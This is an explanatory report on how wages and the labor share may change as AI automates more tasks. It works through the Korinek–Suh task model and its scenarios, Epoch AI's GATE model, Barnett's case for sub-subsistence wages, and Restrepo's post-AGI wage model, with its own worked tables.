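# Projected wages and labor share as AI automates more tasks

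## How automation can first raise wages and then lower them

Economists project wages under AI automation using models that trace what people earn, and what share of total income goes to workers, as machines become able to do more tasks. Most are task-based models, in which an economy produces its output by combining many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Economists built such models decades before current AI, but AI has turned attention to their extreme case, full automation, in which machines can do every task that people can. In several of the models, wages rise for a time as automation spreads and then fall steeply, even though the process driving them stays the same.

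### Tasks, wages and the labor share

A task in these models is much smaller than a job. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small units called atomistic tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding students' questions and reading their faces. Tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and machines can take on the more demanding ones as computing advances. The set of tasks is fixed, so Korinek and Suh treat a new occupation such as prompt engineering as a new combination of existing tasks, like reading an output and deciding whether to try again.

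In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more worker. If another worker would add $300 of output a day and the daily wage is $200, firms will bid up the wage until the gap closes. The effect of automation on wages therefore depends on how much one more worker adds when machines already do most of the tasks.

The labor share is the fraction of total income paid to workers. It connects to the wage through simple arithmetic:

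wage = labor share × output per worker

For small changes, growth in the wage therefore equals growth in output per worker plus growth in the labor share. If output per worker grows by 3 percent and the labor share shrinks by 1 percent of its value, the wage grows by about 2 percent. Something like this happened in the United States in 2025, when real hourly compensation rose 1.3 percent and the labor share ended the year at 53.8 percent, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, put the labor share at 54.1 percent in early 2026, compared with 65 percent in the early 1950s.

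*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that makes wages highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises wages. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labor share is above that level in all twelve industrialized countries they consider, including the United States, and that its decline accounts for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The 16 percent figure is probably only a rough indication, because the estimating formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which makes the result depend partly on the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik also note that the argument fails if the labor share fell because firms gained market power, in which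 case wages would be lower.

### Why scarce tasks hold back output

The models also require a value for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose a restaurant's output depends equally on cooking and serving, with σ at 0.5. If machines double the cooking while serving stays the same, output rises by only a third. Even unlimited cooking could at most double output, because the food still has to be served.

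When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, scarce tasks hold back output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices at enormous speed but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such tasks weak links. Because weak links limit growth, they can be very well paid. In the earlier example, the waiters' work becomes more valuable as the supply of food grows.

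The value of σ is an empirical question. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They start from published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms can respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks as well as by rebalancing existing ones. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if computation quickly loses value as it becomes abundant.

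*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) instead requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to be above 1, because it lets the list of tasks grow and assumes that producers adopt every new one. When σ is below 1, adding a task can reduce output, so producers would not always adopt it. For a fixed list of tasks like Korinek and Suh's, a value below 1 looks better supported.

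### Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed stock of capital

The model builds on two earlier papers. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) presents a growth model in which innovations save labor but require more capital, and shows that only highly productive countries adopt them. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) adds newly created tasks in which people have the advantage. These tasks raise wages and the labor share, while automation lowers the labor share and may lower wages.

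Korinek and Suh leave out new tasks and concentrate on what happens near full automation. In the simplest version of their model the economy has a fixed amount of labor, L, and a fixed amount of capital, K, which covers machines of every kind. Workers and machines can both do the automated tasks, and a unit of capital does them exactly as well as a worker. Only workers can do the rest. As long as labor is scarce, total output Y is

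Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × (share automated)^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (share not automated)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is the general level of productivity. The first term inside the brackets covers the machines' tasks and the second covers the people's. With σ below 1 the powers on K and L are negative, so whichever group of tasks is short of inputs dominates the sum and drags output down.

Firms spread the machines evenly over the automated tasks and the workers evenly over the others. Automating more tasks spreads the machines over more tasks and the workers over fewer, which affects the wage in two ways.

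The productivity effect raises it. A task that had a few scarce workers now gets plentiful machines, the economy produces more, and the human tasks gain value because everything else depends on them. The displacement effect lowers it. Workers from the newly automated task crowd into the tasks that remain, and each additional worker there adds less. With A set to 1, Korinek and Suh's expression for the wage is compact enough to show both at once:

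wage = (output per worker × share not automated)^(1/σ)

The wage rises as long as output per worker grows by a larger factor than the pool of human tasks shrinks. (This differs from writing the wage as the labor share times output per worker, because the labor share already reflects some of each effect.) At the start, automating one percent of all tasks shrinks the human pool by one percent, which a small gain in output can offset. When only ten percent of tasks are left to people, automating the same number shrinks the pool by a tenth. By then the gain in output is also small, because machines are no longer much more plentiful per task than workers. For any fixed amount of capital, the wage therefore rises at first but eventually falls, as the displacement effect outweighs the gain in output.

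Automation can lower wages only so far. While the average automated task has more machines than the average human task has workers, labor is scarce and earns more than capital. Automation narrows that gap, which disappears when the share of tasks automated reaches K/(K+L). Beyond this point there are too many workers for the human tasks, so some return to automated tasks, where machines do the job equally well. Firms will then pay a worker no more than a machine would cost to do the same work, which is the wage collapse. Output is now A × (K+L), and further automation changes neither output nor wages.

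The threshold does not depend on σ. Even if the remaining human tasks are indispensable, wages collapse once there are more than enough people to do them, which happens before full automation.

### A worked example

Suppose σ is 0.5, A is 1, and the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor. The following figures are this report's own calculations from Korinek and Suh's equations.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
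|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 10.99 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 10/11 (about 91%) | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

The wage more than quadruples before it peaks, when about 70 percent of tasks are automated. As automation rises from 70 to 80 percent, output grows by a third, but the share of tasks done by humans also falls by a third, from 30 percent to 20. Output would have to grow by half to offset this, so the wage falls. When 10/11 of tasks are automated, the wage is back to its starting level of 1, nearly four fifths below its peak.

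The labor share starts to fall much earlier than wages do. Workers' share of the economy's income drops from 100 percent to 65 percent while wages are still rising to their peak. A shrinking labor share is therefore poor evidence that wages are about to fall, nor is a long record of rising wages good evidence that automation will keep raising them.

Output never falls in the table. Firms automate a task only when doing so produces more from the available inputs, and past the threshold they gain nothing by automating more. The wage collapse reflects a shift in income from workers to owners of capital, who at 90 percent automation take nearly nine tenths of an output eleven times its starting level. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household both supplies the labor and owns the machines, so it ends up far richer. A household with only its labor to sell would be back to a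 wage of about 1, the same as in an economy with no machines.

With more capital per unit of labor, wages peak at a higher level and after more automation. With one unit of capital per unit of labor, the same equations give a peak wage of about 1.5, at 29 percent automation and a labor share of 85 percent. With ten units, the peak comes at a labor share of 65 percent. This agrees with Autor and Kausik's theorem that the wage-maximizing labor share depends on capital per worker, so there is no single labor share below which further automation lowers wages in every economy.

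A lower σ makes the fall more abrupt. Korinek and Suh keep ten units of capital per unit of labor but set σ to 0.2. Wages then appear to grow exponentially until about 80 percent of tasks are automated. Once automation passes roughly 83 percent, wages drop by about 85 percent, reaching the bottom of the fall by the time automation reaches 10/11. The gap between the wage and the return on capital depends on the ratio of machines per automated task to workers per remaining task, raised to the power 1/σ. That exponent is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 5 when σ is 0.2, so at the lower σ the wage premium from labor's scarcity is much larger and disappears much faster.

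A lower σ also means less warning. With σ at 0.2, the same equations show workers still receiving about 91 percent of income when 80 percent of tasks are automated, compared with 38 percent in the table. If Jones and Tonetti are right that σ is near 0.3, the real economy may be closer to this abrupt case than to the more gradual one in the table.

Both cases hold capital fixed while automation advances, and this assumption matters most for the wage path. In the table, the return on a unit of capital rises from 0.03 at 50 percent automation to 0.98 at 90 percent. Such high returns would attract investment, and more machines per worker would make labor scarce again and raise the wage. Whether wages fall after their initial rise depends on how quickly people build machines compared with how quickly machines become able to do new tasks.

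## Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh turn the static wage curve into a path over time by letting capital grow while automation advances. They assume that computing power, and with it the difficulty of the hardest task a machine can do, grows at a constant rate regardless of what happens in the economy, much as under Moore's law. Capital grows because the household that owns the machines saves part of its income. The path of wages depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation.

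### Saving and the starting point

The household saves more when capital earns more. In the simulations, it discounts the future at 4 percent a year and machines wear out at 10 percent a year, so it plans for rising consumption only if capital earns more than 14 percent. Consumption then grows at half the excess over 14 percent. General productivity, A, is set at 0.5, so once workers and machines are interchangeable, capital earns 50 percent a year and growth settles at half of the 36-point excess, or 18 percent. That rate follows from the settings and isn't a forecast. With A at 0.4, it would be 13 percent.

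All four runs set σ at 0.5 and start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor and 61 percent of tasks automated. Korinek and Suh chose these capital and automation levels to give an initial labor share of 66 percent. With that much capital, the static wage curve in their model peaks at 58 percent automation, so the runs begin just past the peak, where further automation lowers wages unless capital grows. Autor and Kausik estimate that real economies are still before the peak, so the starting point may be somewhat pessimistic.

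The same equations show how fast capital must grow to keep the wage from falling. At the start, it must grow about 0.4 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually, 1.9 percent if full automation is 20 years away, and 7.5 percent if it is five years away. The required rate then rises as fewer tasks are left to humans. Ten years into the 20-year path, even a capital stock that had already doubled would need to grow by more than 9 percent a year.

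### Whether the tasks run out

The long-run outcome depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation they require and consider two possible distributions. In the first, a Pareto distribution, there are always harder tasks. Steady growth in computing then automates a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain. In the second, complexity has an upper limit because a human brain can only do so much computation. Machines pass that limit on a definite date, and the wage on that date equals the machine's return regardless of how much the household has saved.

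| Run | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out | Rise about 2 percent a year, along with output |
| Full automation in 20 years | Shrink in a straight line to zero | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Shrink in a straight line to zero | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink fast, then slowly, and never run out | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

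In the two runs with full automation, output growth settles at 18 percent a year. The wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, and then stays there because general productivity never changes in these runs.

Saving hardly delays the collapse in the five-year run. Without new capital, workers would become too plentiful for the remaining human tasks once machines could do 82 percent of all tasks, which happens after 2.7 years. The 20-year run leaves more time to build machines, so saving delays the collapse by several years. Without new capital, it would come in about year 11.

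In the burst of automation scenario, automation is rapid at first and then continues more slowly without end. Labor initially stops being scarce because the capital stock is still small. The household then accumulates machines at very high returns until there are again more machines per automated task than workers per human task. If 5 percent of tasks stayed human, labor would become scarce again once the economy had more than 19 units of capital per worker. Wages eventually recover, but only after several years at their lowest level.

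The 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, quotes Hinton as expecting AI to match people in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". Hinton had only just come to this view, and spoke of having "suddenly switched my views" (Fortune, 2023). In June 2026 Hinton was still talking about the next 20 years, this time for AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein (Fortune, 2026).

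Hinton was talking about intelligence, but full automation in the model also includes physical work. Korinek assumes that robots follow soon after, but thinks robots able to do anything a person can will probably take longer than five years. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek puts purely cognitive work at only 10 to 20 percent of the economy. The five-year scenario therefore looks extreme even for someone who expects very fast progress in AI. If office work is automated first and much of the rest isn't for a long time, the burst of automation scenario may be a better guide.

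### How fast automation can go before wages stop growing

Wages are not guaranteed to rise even if some tasks always remain unautomated. Korinek and Suh prove (Proposition 7) that the long-run outcome depends on the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The results for the settings used in the four runs are below.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth | Output growth | Labor share tends to |
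|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% | 0% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Up to 9 percent, the pace of automation is what limits growth. The household builds capital quickly enough to equip each newly automated task, and wages grow at the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), which here means twice the rate. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital becomes the limit. Output can't grow faster than 18 percent, and long-run wage growth is

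wage growth = (18 percent − automation rate) / σ

so each extra point of automation costs two points of wage growth. Above 18 percent, machines take over tasks faster than the household can accumulate capital, and the wage collapses to 0.5 and stagnates there.

The labor shares in the first two rows are based on a household that keeps adjusting its saving, as in the four runs. The formula in Proposition 7 instead fixes saving at 56 percent of output, which would give a long-run labor share of 57 percent at 1 percent automation. Growth rates are the same in both cases.

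For the range between 9 and 18 percent, the table gives the limit of the labor share as zero, while the March 2024 text gives it as one. *AGI Scenarios*, the copy on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also gives it as one, and Korinek's own site lists no later version. Zero is correct. At 12 percent automation, wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18, so labor's share of income has to shrink by about 6 percent a year. The proof in the paper's appendix also has capital's share tending to one in this range, which leaves nothing for labor. The error doesn't affect the wage results, but it obscures the odd possibility that wages could grow at double-digit rates forever while workers' share of income fell to almost nothing.

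The same thresholds help explain why bounded complexity lowers wages so much. When the number of tasks left to humans falls by the same amount each year, the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year keeps rising. In the 20-year run, it starts at 5%, passes 9% around year 9, and passes 18% soon after year 14. In the five-year run, it is already 20% at the start.

A lower σ would let wages do well over a wider range of automation speeds, but it would narrow the gap between the speed at which wages grow fastest and the speed at which they collapse. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, wage growth would peak when machines took over 12.6 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and it would still reach zero at 18 percent.

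### Changes to the model that alter the wage path

The most damaging change is adding a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. Korinek and Suh add it to the business-as-usual scenario, in which some tasks always remain for humans. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Each additional machine adds less output because the amount of land is fixed, so the household stops accumulating capital once the return falls to 14 percent, which just covers depreciation and the household's preference for consuming sooner. Automation continues and eventually overtakes the capital stock. The wage ends at 0.14 units of output, compared with 0.5 in the earlier collapses.

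This outcome occurs only if machines' share of tasks keeps approaching 100 percent and technology does not otherwise improve. Korinek points out that high land prices have historically prompted land-saving inventions such as skyscrapers. If such inventions kept pace with the capital stock, they could postpone the peak. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI has since made a fixed factor central to an argument that wages could become very low.

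Automating research, by contrast, can raise wages. After a collapse the wage equals A, the level of general productivity, so it rises when productivity does. Korinek and Suh let machines do research tasks as well, and prove that technology, output and wages all grow without limit in a finite time once automation passes a certain threshold. When machines do half of all research tasks, the threshold for production tasks is one half if earlier discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, and three quarters if discoveries become harder in proportion to the technology already achieved.

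In their simulation, the explosion arrives shortly after year 10. Infinite output isn't physically possible, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to restrain both production and research eventually. They don't model fixed factors and the gains from research together, so they can't tell whether research would make wages recover for a decade, for a century or at all. Even while wages recover in this version, the labor share keeps falling.

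Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labor scarce even if machines could do everything. These jobs might not last, though. Human judges, for example, may become hard to defend if machines are demonstrably fairer. Korinek thinks demand will last longest for work where being human is part of the service, including therapy, childcare, sport, religious ceremonies and the oversight of AI. But to keep paying for human work, customers would have to turn down machine services that keep improving, and Korinek expects the role of human labor to decline greatly in the long run.

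Governments could also deliberately slow automation. In the model, long-run wage growth is highest at a constant pace of 9 percent, the figure from the table. Korinek and Suh apply this limit to the 20-year run. It changes almost nothing for about the first 14 years, because the technology hasn't yet automated as many tasks as the limit allows. After that, wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

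Slowing automation reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. That makes the policy hard to defend if transfers are available. Korinek argues that a small share of the much larger output possible without the slowdown could compensate workers for their lost wages, but he concedes that the politics may be difficult. Slowing automation is more attractive to someone who doubts that owners of capital would agree to the transfer.

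In a further variation, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Once machines can do a worker's hardest task, that worker earns only the same return as a machine, while the shrinking group of workers who can do harder tasks earns more and more. The average wage could therefore stay high even after most people's pay had collapsed.

The other variation assumes that computing hardware can do only the tasks it was built for. When a software advance suddenly makes many tasks automatable, people keep doing them until firms have installed enough hardware. Wages fall while the hardware is displacing people and start to rise again once it has taken over those tasks completely. Korinek and Suh suggest that the rapid rise of language models may be such an episode. If so, wages could fall first and then rise, the reverse of the order in the main model.

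### Do new jobs require new abilities?

The case for bounded complexity rests on the claim that new occupations only recombine old elementary tasks. The obvious objection is that new kinds of work keep appearing. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham relays a version of this objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that many people today do narrow versions of what was once called the work of a "scribe" or "philosopher". That work used to make up less than 1 percent of tasks, so anyone measuring the economy then would have badly underestimated how much of it there would be later.

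Trammell's example challenges the timing of the collapse more than its cause. Korinek and Suh hold fixed the list of elementary tasks and each task's weight in the economy. Even if the list is complete, the weights could shift toward whatever machines still do badly, as Trammell's example suggests they did in the past. The pool of human work would then shrink more slowly than computing trends imply, and the household would have more time to build capital.

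Under full automation, new jobs no longer offer workers this escape. A machine that can do every elementary task, including deciding which tasks to combine, can also do any new job made from them. Past job creation is weak evidence against this, because machines have never before been able to do all the component tasks. The introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* makes the more general point that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it has done so thus far because people were the bottleneck.

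Korinek agrees with economists who reply that people will always keep a comparative advantage in something, but he argues that this doesn't determine their wage. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some work, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. The model is consistent with his argument, since everyone still has work after the wage collapse.

Anyone who defends an endless tail has to explain where the harder tasks would come from. Current human ability can't supply them, because a finite brain can't do tasks of unlimited complexity. Law and custom might supply them, which is how Korinek and Suh justify the tail in their burst scenario. Nottingham raises the possibility that AI could extend people's abilities, letting them take on harder work as machines advance. Those abilities would have to keep growing indefinitely, and fast enough to keep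 people ahead of improving machines.

Bounded complexity therefore seems the better assumption for the very long run, although the limit could be so far away that wages behave for decades as if it didn't exist. Even that may overstate how well workers would do, because high wages are themselves a reason to automate the work that earns them, a point Nottingham credits to Trammell. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation advances at the same pace regardless of wages. If developers instead concentrated on the tasks where labor was most expensive, they would try hardest to automate the last human tasks just when those tasks paid best.

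## Epoch AI's GATE model and its case for very low wages

In Korinek and Suh's model, computing power advances at the same rate whatever happens in the economy. In GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), it depends on how much people invest. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) built GATE at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more investment.

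Epoch's warning about very low wages comes from a separate essay by Matthew Barnett, one of the contributors to its GATE model. GATE doesn't report wages, but its equations imply a wage, and that wage's path near full automation leads directly to the first step of Barnett's argument.

### How GATE works

In the model, computing power goes to training larger AI systems, which extends the range of tasks they can do, and to running those systems, which supplies "digital workers". A digital worker is the amount of computing power needed to match one person at one task, and the hardest task needs a billion times as much as the easiest. By default, machines can do 10 percent of tasks at the start of 2025, when the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations. Full automation requires a training run of about 10^36.5 operations, counting better algorithms as extra operations.

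In GATE, people and digital workers are interchangeable within an automated task. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.61, based on published estimates between 0.45 and 0.87. The tasks together form a combined labor input, which produces output alongside ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. An imaginary planner, who knows how automation will unfold, divides output between consumption and investment to make the average household as well off as possible over time.

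Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the default run, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The run also shows growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely".

Much of this speed comes from investment. The planner foresees the payoff from full automation and puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. Actual American spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

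Potlogea and Ho also report an alternative run with three assumptions that slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. Investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks. Displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year, about the fastest rate East Asian economies achieved in the 20th century, when 40 percent of tasks are automated, and it passes 30 percent around full automation.

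### The wage implied by GATE

Erdil and colleagues write that the model can't yet produce wages, prices or interest rates, and they don't list the labor share among its outputs. The production function still implies a wage, which is the marginal product of labor. The wage and labor share figures below are this report's own calculations from that function, using Epoch's default settings. They keep ordinary capital fixed and, as Epoch does, hold all other productivity constant.

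Suppose first that digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks never hold back output. If people move freely to the remaining tasks, then

wage relative to no automation = (1 / share not automated)^(0.65/(1−σ))

where 0.65 is the exponent on labor in the production function. With Epoch's σ, the whole exponent comes to 1.65.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if workers move freely | No movement: wage in remaining tasks | No movement: average over all workers |
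|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 10 |

People still crowd into fewer tasks, but with unlimited digital workers the productivity effect always outweighs the displacement effect, so the wage rises until full automation. The labor share stays at 65 percent because digital workers are too plentiful to earn anything. When the last task is automated, the wage drops to what one more digital worker would add to output, which is zero in this extreme case.

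These increases depend heavily on σ. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the wage is 1.9 times its original level at 50 percent automation and 8.5 times at 90 percent.

In the version of GATE where workers can't change tasks, 90 percent automation leaves a tenth of the workforce earning 100 times the original wage. Everyone else earns nothing, because an extra person adds no output to a task already full of digital workers. The average wage still rises tenfold, so reporting only the average would hide the fact that most workers earn nothing.

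The number of digital workers will be limited, so the next table shows the wage path for a fixed number of them per person, assuming for simplicity that they spread evenly over the automated tasks and that people move freely.

| Digital workers per person | Peak wage | Automation at the peak | Labor share at the peak | Final wage | Final labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 60% | 46% | 0.43 | 6% |
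| 100 | 6.5 | 83% | 38% | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 93% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.06% |

With more digital workers, wages peak higher and later but then fall further. Before full automation, digital workers mostly make human tasks more valuable by supplying plenty of everything else. Afterward, they compete with people for the same buildings and machines, and each tenfold increase in the combined human and digital workforce cuts the wage by 55 percent.

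The fall below the starting wage depends on keeping ordinary capital fixed. If capital grew in proportion to the combined workforce, the final wage would return to 1. The fall also depends on constant productivity, which Erdil and colleagues assumed partly because letting AI speed up research would, in many settings, make growth accelerate without limit. Korinek and Suh's results suggest that research sped up by AI could raise wages again after a collapse.

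The numbers in the table are far beyond what current chips could support. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. For comparison, GATE starts with 3.6 billion human workers. But capacity could grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

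### Criticism of GATE from outside economists

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell says growth that fast would require huge gains even in work such as cleaning and mining by hand. The most pessimistic settings he could enter in the online version of the model still gave 10 percent growth by 2030.

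Two of Benzell's objections bear directly on wages. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so people never gain new ones, which is why Benzell calls the decline in the labor share "pre-programmed." Fradkin thinks a declining share is probably a reasonable assumption. The model also applies one σ to every pair of tasks, which treats all tasks as equally easy to substitute for each other. Benzell suggests choosing a low σ, because the few tasks that are hard to replace will hold back the economy even if most are easy to replace. A low σ would make the wage gains before full automation smaller, as the calculation with σ at 0.3 shows.

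Potlogea and Ho say they tried adding the constraints that skeptics expect to slow growth, and growth still accelerated sharply in most simulations. They argue that adding more and more constraints risks forcing the model to produce a result chosen in advance. They also note that some AI researchers find GATE too conservative. Epoch AI's documentation for the model describes the results as conditional on their assumptions and doesn't present them as Epoch AI's own forecasts.

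This is a fair defense of the claim that partial automation could greatly speed up growth, but it gives less support to any conclusion about wages, because none of the three brakes adds new human tasks or accounts for physical work. The model's announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that software alone can replace people in every task in the model, though in practice much of that work would need robots. If robots are slow to arrive, people would keep scarce and well-paid tasks for longer than the default run implies.

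### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is concerned with what happens after full automation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as he defines it, can replace people in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones. Deploying it is therefore like adding workers. He starts from the production function

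output = productivity × labor^a × capital^b

where a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. More labor lowers the wage unless capital or productivity grows enough to make up for it.

Barnett's first premise is that AGI may multiply faster than ordinary capital. AGI is software, so the number of copies can grow as fast as the hardware they run on. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. The second table above shows a case where AGI grows faster than ordinary capital, and the wage ends below its starting level.

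But Barnett adds that AGI would also build infrastructure and do research, and the resulting innovation could raise productivity fast enough to offset the extra labor's effect on wages. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution, when innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose. He expects this to hold for many years, including after AGI is in wide use.

The third premise is that physical limits must eventually slow innovation. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

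The outcome then depends on fixed factors. If production requires land or energy and investment can't increase the supply, a and b add up to less than 1, so doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output. Wages then fall even when capital grows as fast as labor. This is how growing populations on limited farmland pushed wages down to subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, and Korinek and Suh's run with a fixed factor relies on the same mechanism.

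In the preindustrial economy, subsistence set a floor on wages. When wages fell below it, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI removes that floor, because the lowest sustainable wage becomes the cost of the energy a machine needs to do the work. Barnett thinks this could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Using land for machines could also raise its price, making food more expensive as wages fell.

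He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are personal guesses that account for regulations protecting human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGI with management and government.

World labor income is about $50 trillion, or about $14,000 for each of 3.6 billion workers. If subsistence is a tenth of that, the combined workforce would have to grow roughly 700-fold to push wages that low, given GATE's exponents and fixed capital. That is conceivable within 20 years if AGI arrives early and construction lags far behind. A smaller increase could be enough, because these exponents assume that capital and labor replace each other more easily than most of the estimates cited by Jones and Tonetti suggest.

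The fixed factor lowers wages much more slowly. If land earns 10 percent of income, labor and capital must both grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage to a tenth of its initial level, which would take a century of growth at 26 percent a year with no innovation. If land earns 30 percent, the top of the range GATE allows, a 2,000-fold expansion is enough, which would take a century at about 8 percent a year. Wages would fall faster if land's share of income rose as land became scarcer.

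Barnett's argument from physical limits is a stronger case that wages will eventually fall than that they will fall within 100 years. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for a century only multiplies productivity by 2.7, and Barnett believes the limits are still far away. AGI might reach them much sooner by speeding up research, but the same research would raise wages in the meantime.

Barnett answers the objection about comparative advantage much as Korinek does, arguing that the principle shows that people gain from specializing and trading, but not that they gain enough to buy food.

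Low wages need not mean poverty, however, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare for that reason, but he worries that people might lose this other income through expropriation or violent revolution when their wages could no longer support them.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work given enough computing power (compute). In the model, compute grows without limit but is finite at any moment.

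Scarce compute keeps wages above zero. If replacing a worker takes 100 units of compute, employing the worker frees those units for other uses, and the worker earns the value of what they produce there. People earn the most by specializing in the work that saves the most compute.

Computers eventually take on all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow. The limit on wages still applies to those jobs, because firms would automate any that paid more than the cost of the compute needed to do them.

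Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve the bottleneck work for people. In the standard theory of trade, a large enough country makes both goods itself, and its costs set their prices. AGI is like such a country, so the price of human work comes to depend on the cost of compute.

The labor share tends to zero because compute keeps growing while the amount of compute that human work can save doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so ten billion people would perform at most 10^28. He also cites an estimate of 10^54 for the economy's long-run computing capacity.

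Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A small representative group of workers could leave to set up an economy without AGI and produce as much per person as before. In a competitive economy, no such rearrangement can raise total output, so the group must already be earning at least that much. The result applies to workers as a whole, so some individuals may still lose.

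The proof requires that people and compute be the only scarce resources. If the group also needs land, it has to compete with the AGI economy for that land, and the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true of ordinary capital in GATE's calculation, where wages end lower than they started. Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about how scarce other resources will be, and Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

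Restrepo finds that even when the supply of land is fixed, the total of wages and land rents can't fall. That protects people as a group, since they own both the land and their labor, but it doesn't protect someone who owns no land.

Restrepo and Barnett also differ on innovation. In Restrepo's model, if AGI can do scientific work, technology improves for as long as compute grows, so wages rise without end even as the labor share goes to zero. In Barnett's argument, physical limits would eventually stop that rise.

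How wages get to this point depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and workers' pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task they can do. Until then, Restrepo expects workers with skills AI still lacks to earn large premiums while the pay of others falls. The wage paths calculated from GATE are closer to this second case.

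## Projections to 2030 when AI automates cognitive work first

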